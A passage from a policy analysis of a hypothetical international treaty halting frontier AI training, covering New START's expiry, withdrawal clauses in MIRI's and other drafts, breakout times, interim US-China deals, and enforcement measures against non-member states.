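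On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after expiry if the United States did too. Russia would then decide whether to continue, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. In October Trump said the offer sounded "like a good idea", but in January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", according to a fact sheet by NTI (2026), a nuclear security organisation. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) that Washington never formally replied, but the limits could lapse without a reply.

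Hours after the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated", according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). He wanted a new, modernised treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said an extension would not have been beneficial even if it had been legal, because the treaty covered neither Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons nor China's growing arsenal. He also said the United States had weapons in reserve that it could deploy on the president's order.

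Russia declared that neither side was bound by New START any longer. But on 11 February its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, and that he expected it to do so for the foreseeable future. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that the two sides had discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiations for New START, warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

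The two governments were left with no inspections and only a Russian promise that depended on American behaviour. The main obstacle to a replacement was that Washington wanted to include China, which wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first. An AI treaty could end in a similar way if a government let it lapse in the hope of a better one that included another country.

The expiry did not lead to quick negotiations. On 20 October, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States on the subject, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reported no concrete agreement beyond a pledge to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear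 pledge* reported that the leaders set no timetable for the talks.

The United States and Russia could tolerate such a delay because each still had thousands of warheads to deter the other. A delay after an AI treaty lapsed would be riskier, because within nine months developers who had prepared for the expiry date could have completed training runs far larger than any before the halt.

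## Leaving a treaty that is already in force

New START's limits ended for both countries on the same day. A treaty with no end date can instead lose members one at a time, because arms control treaties usually give each member the right to withdraw. An AI treaty's withdrawal terms would determine how much warning the other members get and whether the departing state keeps the chips it would need to build superintelligence.

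### The ordinary rules

The supreme-interests clause in most modern arms control treaties lets a state leave "if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter" of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state doesn't need approval from a court or council. It remains bound until the notice period ends, which is three months under the Biological Weapons Convention, six under the 1991 START treaty and 12 under the Outer Space Treaty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, also keeps a departing state bound while it is fighting a war.

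If a treaty has no exit clause, the default rules come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 54, a state can always leave if every other party consents. Without that consent, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In those cases, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause, the UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that it could not. A halt treaty without an exit clause would probably bind its members in the same way, since its purpose would fail if any one of them could leave.

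Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused, so a government that had secretly started a race could not cite the race as a reason to leave. Finke thinks the most likely case for AI is that a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But if the treaty set out measures against outsiders, that would show its drafters had foreseen this. Courts are also reluctant to accept arguments based on Article 62. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use one to leave a treaty on dams on the Danube.

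The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. China joined in 1997. No court could force either country to stay in a treaty, so the rules mostly affect how justified other governments feel in punishing a departure.

### Two exit clauses for AI

MIRI's draft agreement lets a state withdraw under a supreme-interests clause with 12 months' notice. Article XV requires the departing state to spend that year helping the others certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Anything it hands over must leave its territory. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions, the draft's term for last-resort measures that include sabotage and military strikes.

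Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They want strong barriers because one departure could lead others to follow, and because sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the NPT. Putting the duties inside the notice period makes legal sense, since a treaty cannot normally impose new obligations on a state that has already left. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has nearly the same exit clause and adds an earlier safeguard. Before letting a member import chipmaking equipment, officials would weigh the risk that it might withdraw.

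Article XV does not set a schedule for the notice year, so a government could keep all its chips until the last month and then refuse to give them up. Unlike the NPT, it does not require a written statement of reasons. In the MIRI version, the United States and China could also obstruct the process, because each would keep its veto on the Executive Council during its notice period. If the United States were leaving, it could block a challenge inspection of one of its own sites or reject every proposed destination for its chips.

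Finke proposes that members give four months' notice before leaving the treaty. He wants them to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a hypothetical country outside the treaty that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. He reports that the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so he sets the notice period to match. This would be shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

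That calculation assumes a limit close to the size of today's largest training runs. If the limit were MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, an outsider would need only about a thousand H100s for a month, and it could install those much faster than it could build a frontier data centre. Finke's reasoning would then give a notice period of weeks. His rule also protects the member that wants to leave, whereas MIRI's protects the members that stay. A compromise of eight months would satisfy neither concern, because a member facing a fast outsider would still be trapped in the treaty and the other members would still have no control over a departing member's chips.

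If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Members might still be able to leave. If an outsider became a serious competitor a few years later, a member could claim a right to withdraw under Article 62. The members would have left out the clause because they thought this could not happen, which is close to what the article requires a state to show. The treaty would contain no agreed procedure for handling the claim, but under the convention's general rules the member would normally have to give the others three months to object. A clause with clear terms would probably be safer than an argument over whether a right to leave exists.

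### What a departing state could build

Whether a notice period is long enough depends on breakout time, which is much longer for a state that has to build a data centre first than for one that already has the chips installed. xAI's *Our gigafactory* reports that the company built its first large cluster in Memphis in four months and then doubled it to 200,000 chips in 92 days. It used an existing factory building, however, and few developers have come close to that pace. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI's next site reached 200 megawatts in six months, while comparable clusters built by others took about 15 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that reaching one gigawatt takes between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days from when a building has its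 roof to when it can operate.

If the United States or China left the treaty, it would not have to build data centres before resuming large training runs, because both countries already have large ones that would stay in use during a halt. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4's run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could perform about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a month, nearly as much as Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. At that rate, it would pass MIRI's cap in about an hour and a half.

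The table covers a hypothetical state that has one such site, gives notice on day 1, and uses the whole site for training as soon as it is free to or stops complying.

| | Finke's clause | MIRI's clause, if the state obeys | MIRI's clause, if the state defies it from day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The departing state at month 4 | No forbidden training yet, but it is now free to start; at xAI's pace it also has a new cluster of 100,000 chips | No forbidden training; it still has any chips it has not yet given up | About 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP of forbidden training |
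| The departing state at month 12 | About 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times Grok 4's run | No cluster above 16 H100s | About 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The other parties at month 4 | Free to train if they also gave notice on day 1 | The treaty still binds them | The treaty still binds them; they can impose sanctions or act against the site |
| The other parties at month 12 | Level with the departing state if they gave notice on day 1; half as much training if they waited until month 4 | They keep their chips but cannot train above the cap | No large training runs unless they break the treaty too |

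Under Finke's clause, the other members would lose ground by delaying their own notice. If China gave notice and the United States waited four months to do the same, China would train freely for four months while the United States was still serving out its notice. At full pace, that would use up four months of a seven-month American lead. A government whose rival gave notice would therefore be tempted to give its own the same day, if only as a precaution, and one withdrawal could end the treaty before anyone had trained anything. The treaty could reduce this risk by letting members cancel a precautionary notice without penalty, or by setting a date for emergency talks within the four months.

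MIRI's clause would work well if the departing state obeyed it. A state with 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the training speed assumed earlier. But a government that wanted to build superintelligence would gain nothing by leaving this way, because it would lose the chips it needed. It would be more likely to expel the inspectors and keep its chips. The clause would still matter, since that government could not claim to be leaving lawfully and the other members would know at once that it had broken the treaty. But they could not lawfully start training in response without leaving the treaty themselves, which would require them to give up their own chips.

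The breakout time would also shrink during the treaty if members kept buying chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued during a halt, training that took a month on the largest site at the start would take about three days on the largest site two years later. Breakout time also depends partly on how capable a state's existing AI is, which inspectors cannot measure by counting chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, warns that a state with AI able to automate AI research might break out very quickly even with few chips. To prevent this, governments might have to delete their strongest systems and go back to weaker ones, and it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

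*Agreements Have a Clock* models a similar effect with assumed numbers, including a doubling of computing capacity every six months. A follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused if it broke out at the start of a mutual pause. If it broke out after two years, it would need only 5.7 months, although the gap in ability would be the same. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

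The model then estimates how long it remains worth paying for enough monitoring to deter a secret breakout. In its main example, monitoring becomes too expensive about 19 months into the pause, when the time left to respond falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A state that gave notice before leaving would give others more time to respond. If the follower left openly after two years, it would reach the old frontier just under ten months after announcing its departure under Finke's clause. But a state that breaks out secretly gives no notice, so a longer notice period cannot make up for weak monitoring.

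### How three withdrawals went

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It had no supreme-interests clause, though a party at war could suspend its obligations. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last until at least 31 December 1936 and end only after a party had given two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, less than 13 years after signing, in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. Finke gives a minimum term of about 14 years but also writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, which conflicts with these dates.

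Japan's two-year notice ended the Washington Naval Treaty for all five powers. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The United States and Japan each started one before the end of that year, and Japanese designers had been working on theirs, the *Yamato*, since 1934. The long notice meant that no country surprised the others, but it did not lead to a replacement treaty that included Japan. Advance notice also mattered less for battleships, which took about four years to build, than it would for AI, because a developer with its chips already installed could finish a very large training run in the first month after a halt ended.

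Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause when no outsider poses a threat. The treaty restrained battleship building for more than a decade, although he notes that several parties violated it in spirit or outright. But Japan left as soon as the terms allowed. The treaty may show that a minimum term can hold a reluctant party for a while, but it gives little reason to think that a party would stay longer because it had no emergency withdrawal clause.

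North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT showed a weakness in the treaty's notice period, which Article X sets at three months, not the six that Finke gives. North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and said that only one day of the old notice remained. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors it had already expelled. The United States and many other governments do not accept that the withdrawal was valid.

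The dispute over its legal status made little practical difference. North Korea kept the reactor and the plant it used to extract plutonium, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for acting against a state that has left. Their rule on surrendering equipment addresses the main failure in this case, which was that North Korea could leave with the means to make a bomb. But Article XV does not address the possibility that a government could give notice, cancel it after 11 months, and later claim to need only one more month. Drafters could prevent this with a sentence requiring a new notice to run in full.

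The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was orderly. The 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither side could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. Russia called the decision a mistake, but the treaty gave it no way to contest the American judgement. Russia responded by abandoning START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force, but the two countries had signed a new agreement on reducing warheads a few weeks earlier.

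Russia could respond mildly because the United States did not install its first interceptors in Alaska until 2004, two years after the treaty ended, and Russia had far more missiles than a few interceptors could stop. By contrast, a rival that left a halt treaty might have a much more capable AI within months, and no existing stockpile would protect the others. The ABM case still shows how low the legal barrier to leaving is. A threat from countries outside the treaty, much like the one Finke has in mind, was enough reason for a great power to leave.

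### Making it physically harder to leave

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger barriers to leaving that their draft does not include. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters that would let it shut them down permanently. Chipmakers could build new chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries. Or members could keep important AI hardware in other countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the treaty.

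Shut-off switches would work quickly and without an airstrike. The main difficulty is that the departing state would physically hold the switches in its own data centres. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chip security would withstand a determined government. If a state secretly disabled its own switches before giving notice, it could turn off its rivals' clusters on the first day and have the only large ones still running. Working switches would also be dangerous in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, because a shut-off would disable everyday services that depended on existing AI.

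Licences are safer in one respect, because a chip would stop when its licence expired, without anyone having to send a signal. But they would have to be short. With a 30-day licence, the Atlanta site could finish a run almost as large as Grok 4's before its chips stopped. With a one-day licence, it could still do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 times MIRI's cap. The locks would also apply only to new chips. If the world's stock doubled every year, three-quarters of it would have locks after two years, but the old chips that still worked would remain available to a departing state. MIRI argues that the danger comes from the number of chips outside control, not their share of the total.

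Hardware held abroad is the hardest for its owner to tamper with. The host country would have to be willing to seize American or Chinese property, and both the United States and China would have to trust it to do so impartially. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran similarly shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, but it kept thousands of centrifuges and built up a new stock after the United States left the deal in 2018. An AI treaty would have to place chipmaking equipment abroad as well as chips, or a state could replace the chips it had lost.

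Great powers would probably refuse most of these exit conditions today. No nuclear arms treaty has allowed one superpower to disable the other's weapons. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could contain tracking or remote shut-off functions, so Beijing already treats such devices as a threat. American officials reject even a drift towards global governance, and the United States would have more to lose. The three largest data centres in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are all American, and each can draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. American investment in AI infrastructure was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A president would find it hard to promise to destroy or export all that infrastructure as a condition of leaving a treaty.

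American critics also doubt that making exit hard would bind both sides equally. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank in the Washington area, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to block enforcement. If that is right, a legal duty to surrender chips would restrain Washington more than Beijing. This is a reason to prefer barriers that work physically, such as a licence that expires whether or not a government respects the treaty. The American record is also a concern, since the United States has withdrawn from the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and, twice, the Paris climate agreement.

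A hard exit could discourage countries from joining, but an easy one would not guarantee that they did. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, although they could have left on three months' notice. The stronger objection is that a government with no acceptable way out may cheat instead, as Finke warns. Whether it would depends on the quality of monitoring. Suppose that staying in the treaty is worth 0 to a government. Secretly building superintelligence first is worth 100, being caught costs 150, and leaving openly to race against rivals who have had a warning is worth 20. If monitoring catches 35% of cheats, cheating is worth

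0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 150 = 12.5.

If leaving were easy, the government would leave openly, because that is worth more to it than cheating. If leaving meant losing its chips and gained it nothing, it would cheat. If monitoring caught half of all cheats, however, cheating would be worth −25, and the government would stay in the treaty if leaving were hard but still leave if it were easy. Barriers to leaving therefore help only once monitoring is good. Before that, they may lead a government to cheat secretly instead of leaving openly. Negotiators could start with a short notice period and make leaving harder as inspectors proved that they could find hidden chips. Governments would have to agree to this in advance, because each would become less willing to accept the barriers as it came closer to wanting to leave.

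### If the United States or China leaves

One country's departure does not normally end a treaty with many members, although Japan's notice did end the Washington treaty. But MIRI's draft relies on the United States and China to run the Executive Council and approve medium-sized training runs together. If one of them left before the Council had grown, the other would govern the agreement alone. The draft has no rule for replacing the departing country's inspectors or its vote. Britain or Japan might not stay in an agreement that only China could amend, and countries close to China would likewise object to one that only the United States could amend. The 15-member council in the earlier draft could continue more easily, because the remaining members could decide most matters by majority.

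The effect on the other members would depend on whether China or the United States left. If China left, the United States and its partners would still control most of the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and could use it to slow China down. They might keep the halt for a while, particularly if they were ahead and China had few spare chips. If the United States left, the country with the largest data centres and the leading AI companies would be racing. The remaining members would include the countries that make the machines and the chips, but the Netherlands, Germany and Japan depend on the United States for their defence and might not be willing to cut off its supplies. China would then have little reason to keep to the halt.

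Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but not why the state should keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. A new American president, for example, might leave the treaty while inspectors were reporting perfect compliance by China. The president might also be able to leave without Congress's approval. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress, and a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by members of the House who objected.

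A domestic law could slow down a president who wanted to end the halt by leaving the treaty. If Congress had already written the limits on training into ordinary law, as phased plans propose, companies would still have to obey them after the withdrawal until Congress changed the law, although an administration opposed to the limits might enforce them weakly. But if the law applied only while the treaty was in force, whoever could end the treaty could also end the domestic limits. Legislators who wanted a way out would probably ask for that condition.

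## Smaller agreements when a full treaty is out of reach

Governments that cannot finish negotiating a halt treaty, or do not want its exit terms, may still agree to something smaller. An interim deal could last a few months, cover only the largest data centres, or consist of promises that no legislature has to approve. Its main purpose is to give governments time to reach a better agreement, so its value depends on whether it slows AI development and whether the better agreement follows.

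### A crude deal within weeks

A 2026 forum post, *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, argues that governments should start with a quick, crude deal. Its author expects a president who suddenly takes superintelligence seriously to face something like the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which about 15 people made the main decisions over 13 days. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and two more to implement.

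In the post's outline, the government spends two to four weeks in a "scramble" to reach an interim deal, mostly by executive action. That deal gives officials about three months to prepare a durable agreement that involves other countries and perhaps Congress. Safe superintelligence could come later, if people want it and know how to build it.

Under the interim deal, companies could keep developing AI until just before recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can understand or control. According to the post, there is no political will to stop now, and past development has brought real benefits and useful experience with advanced systems. The post lists five mechanisms.

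| Mechanism | What it limits | How governments would check it | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop before recursive self-improvement | Training of a model that could do it, probably through strict rules for data centres above a set size | Inspection of those data centres; the post leaves open how to tell that the point is near | Within weeks, though the rules might not affect anyone at first |
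| A Pacing Charter among leading American companies | Whatever the companies promise not to do | The companies verify one another's conduct and show the results to the government | During the scramble, because it is voluntary |
| A deal with China | The same kind of training in China, on terms still to be settled | Spies, satellites and inspections | Washington could begin some of its own measures before China agrees |
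| Closer scrutiny of the few data centres able to do such training | Nothing by itself | Tools that security agencies already trust | At once |
| An emergency programme to develop verification technology | Nothing by itself | Not applicable | As soon as the interim deal begins |

Deciding when to stop looks like the hardest part. The author asks how anyone would know that the condition had been met, but does not answer. Inspectors can measure a data centre, but its size is a poor guide to what the model inside can do, and a company has a strong incentive to argue that it is still a safe distance from the stopping point. A cap that applies from the first day, such as MIRI's, avoids this argument but requires governments to give up more.

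A three-month halt would be fairly safe for the country that is ahead. The author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped, partly because it would have no new American models to learn from. If China ignored the deal, the United States would still be seven to 11 months ahead when it ended. If the lead were instead the six to nine months estimated earlier, and China kept moving at full pace, the United States would be three to six months ahead.

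A short deal also limits the build-up of unused capacity. At the growth rates assumed in the earlier chip stockpile example, after a three-month deal a developer could do a training run with about 1.6 times the effective compute of its last one, compared with six times after a one-year deal.

Three months is probably too short to negotiate a durable agreement among "all nations". The author relies on a surge of money and talent. Fewer than 100 people now work full-time on verifying limits on advanced AI, and the author would not be surprised if that number grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold after the scramble. More engineers could develop inspection tools faster, but they could not settle what Washington and Beijing should each give up, which Friedman considers the central disagreement. If the talks took two years, China could overtake the United States unless it had accepted limits too.

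The post asks what should happen if the deal falls apart, how countries could leave it in an orderly way, and who should approve a return to full-speed development. It warns that people who would profit from resuming, or from never resuming, might control that decision. A fallback provision should settle these questions, but negotiators with only a few weeks would be tempted to leave them out.

### Limiting only what inspectors can see

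Governments can also narrow a deal by leaving out whatever is hardest to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1963, when they could not agree on how to check for underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, neither number came from a technical expert, and each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty they signed that year banned tests everywhere except underground.

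An AI deal on the same lines would start with large data centres, because outsiders can see the buildings and their power supply, and owners can be made to hand over records of chip use. It would leave out research on better training methods, so its limits would weaken as those methods improved.

*Proving the Negative* considers a still smaller agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and forbid undeclared ones. Both could keep building more capable systems, but neither would surprise the other. The article argues that this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A leading country that expected lasting dominance would lose by giving warning, so the governments most worried about the race would be the hardest to persuade.

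Even at this level of monitoring, each additional check may reveal something valuable about a country's technology, but protecting those secrets leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents can then use that doubt to demand more checks. An interim deal may avoid some of these problems, since frightened governments might accept intrusive inspections for three months that they would refuse for 20 years.

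### Agreements that do not wait for ratification

Getting two-thirds of the US Senate to consent to a treaty could take longer than the interim deal would last. Governments have at least three ways to avoid this delay, some more binding than others.

The quickest of these agreements is a political commitment, which governments do not intend to be legally binding. Under the Vienna Convention, a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, "whatever its particular designation", so calling it an "accord" or a "joint declaration" does not determine whether it is binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a set of political commitments, which let President Obama conclude it without Senate approval and let President Trump abandon it by announcement in 2018. A political commitment also gives a president no new power over companies, so an American promise to cap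 training runs would depend on existing law or on voluntary measures such as the Pacing Charter.

Provisional application is firmer. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force, if the treaty says so or the negotiating states agree in some other way. The legal effects long remained unclear (Gómez-Robledo, *The Provisional Application of Treaties*, 2018). The UN's International Law Commission has since drawn up a guide that treats the arrangement as legally binding, though the guide itself is not. According to the guide, states are free not to use provisional application, and their domestic law may limit it.

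The United States and China could sign MIRI's draft, for example, and provisionally apply the training cap and the duty to report chips from the same day, leaving the harsher rules on withdrawal until ratification. Either could easily drop the arrangement, because unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join, and Article 25 sets no notice period. Drafters can add one. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied provisionally from 1948, required 60 days' notice, and it governed much of world trade for 47 years without formally entering into force.

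A national halt would make provisional application much more useful. If Congress had already limited training runs by law, a president could apply a matching treaty cap from the day the treaty was signed. Without such a law, the United States might be obliged to China to keep a limit that the president had no power to impose on American companies. The phased plans have a practical advantage here because they put the domestic law first.

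Governments can also make parallel national declarations, in which each announces its own restraint and expects the others to respond. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service without a treaty or inspections, although American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Such declarations are usually the easiest commitments to abandon, but they can have legal force. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding.

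### Whether a weak deal prevents a strong one

The case for a smaller deal is that the alternative may be no deal. A deal that covers a rival country lowers the chance that the rival builds superintelligence while talks continue, and inspections give each side some evidence about whether the other is complying. Even a deal that sets no limits on AI can keep officials talking. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

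Critics worry that a weak deal uses up the political will for a strong one. The 1963 test ban is some evidence for this. It ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out about two-thirds of all their nuclear tests underground after signing it, and a comprehensive treaty took another 33 years. However, the negotiators had failed to agree on a comprehensive ban in 1963, so it is unclear that they gave one up. Aviation is a clearer case, because the EU kept deferring its own, stronger charge while the weak global scheme developed. The ozone agreements are a counterexample, because a convention that set no binding limits led to the binding Montreal Protocol.

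A calculation with assumed numbers shows how much displacement a small deal can afford. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% with no agreement and 10% under a full treaty, and that governments have a 20% chance of reaching that treaty if they sign nothing smaller first. The overall risk is then

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 50%.

If a smaller deal would reduce the risk to 55% on its own, signing it lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of a full treaty stays above about 11%. The deal could therefore cut that chance almost in half, from 20%, and still be worth signing. A deal that limits nothing leaves the risk at 60%, so it is worth signing only if it raises the chance of a full treaty above 20% or brings some other benefit.

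A weak deal might also freeze an advantage. The 1972 interim agreement on long-range missiles, part of the SALT talks, froze the number of launchers for five years, leaving the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The United States accepted this partly because it had more warheads, but the Senate asked that any later treaty give both sides equal limits. The agreement did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added more. It expired in 1977, although both governments said they would continue to observe it. They signed its successor in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

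Beijing might refuse an AI deal that froze each country at its present level, because that would preserve the American lead, while Washington might refuse a common ceiling because it would let China catch up. A three-month term makes either arrangement easier to accept, but each renewal would make the advantage it gives one side look more permanent.

Leaders and voters may also mistake a weak deal for safety. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. An expiry date reduces that danger because it obliges governments to say publicly what they have achieved, but it also gives the side that wants to resume development a convenient moment to do so.

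### The American and Chinese commitments so far

The incident warnings that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November, do not limit training, research or chips. War on the Rocks notes that the September agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and is not arms control. The governments could start it quickly because it requires so little, but Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the Shenzhen summit that they still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

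The understanding on military AI comes closer to a limit, but it is a political commitment that neither side can easily check.

By the test above, these commitments help bring about a halt only if they make stronger ones more likely. They may be worthwhile anyway, because a warning could prevent an AI accident from becoming a military crisis. There is little evidence that they lead to limits. Xi called in Shenzhen for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), while Trump rejected any attempt to control the technology. Talks can also lapse. The two governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, yet China described the September 2026 meeting as the first.

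The United States and China have shown in their trade relations that they can keep a temporary deal going. They have extended a tariff truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, though its future may depend on the mid-December meeting in Miami. George Chen, a consultant quoted there, recommends starting with something easy to build trust, but he was talking about farm goods, which he contrasted with AI and chips. Chips are also a weaker inducement than they might appear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, while it tries to develop its own.

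For now, the talks can hardly displace a stronger agreement, because the two governments are not negotiating one. That risk would grow if Congress took up a halt in 2027 and opponents argued that the dialogue already dealt with the problem.

Bill Bishop, in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, suggests making the talks permanent, with quarterly meetings in a neutral country and working groups in between. Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism and drafted the proposal with an AI model, doubts it is politically feasible. He wants to manage specific shared risks, such as nuclear accidents and engineered organisms, and does not propose a limit on development. But permanent working groups could draft an interim deal much faster than officials who meet only around summits.

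A modest next step would be to require advance notice of very large training runs, as in the second stage of MIRI's plan. The notices could go through the incident channel, but the governments would have to agree on what they should contain. Berkowitz found in September that the governments had not made clear what to report even for accidents.

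## Pressure on countries that stay outside

A deal binds only the governments that accept it, and a single capable country outside it could still build superintelligence. Supporters of a halt therefore also propose ways to pressure outsiders. The most detailed proposals, in MIRI's draft agreement and the treaty draft on the book's website, range from diplomacy to air strikes. Both drafts assume that the leading states have already agreed among themselves.

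### From diplomacy to air strikes

If diplomacy fails to bring a country in, Scher and colleagues would turn first to export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets a "presumption of denial" for selling these chips and machines to outsiders, while members could normally sell chips to one another. Members would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Phones and many cars contain such chips, so the controls could affect much more than a country's access to AI.

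The next steps are economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, members may turn to what the drafts call Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware.

The drafts describe these actions as a last resort, but they set no timetable for escalation and let governments skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could cover most serious cases, because a forbidden training run might take only a month and sanctions rarely change a government's policy that quickly.

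### What Article XII permits

Article XII, which is nearly the same in both drafts, lets any member act without asking the others. The member needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, or imminently intends to. Neither draft defines credible evidence. The book's version assumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would only have to show that a training run was too large, without having to prove what its developers intended.

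The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting government must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the action to take territory, change a regime, extract resources or pursue wider military aims. As soon as security allows, the government must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, names the targeted activities and assets, and promises to stop once specified conditions are met.

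The action has to end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, inspectors verify that the target's chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or the acting government decides that the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat a measured action as aggression.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions on the government responsible or require it to give up AI hardware. The consensus rule in MIRI's version would probably let the United States or China block a finding against itself. The book's larger council decides by majority and reports its reviews to all the parties.

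Article XII applies to members, countries that never joined and countries that have left. A member that objects to an action can demand an explanation, which the acting government must give within five days. A country outside the agreement has no such right and could not complain to the Council if a member bombed its data centre. To satisfy the coalition, it would have to give up its chips or admit inspectors from a body it had refused to join. A country that followed the rules for leaving would have no large clusters to attack, so among former members the article mainly affects those that keep their chips.

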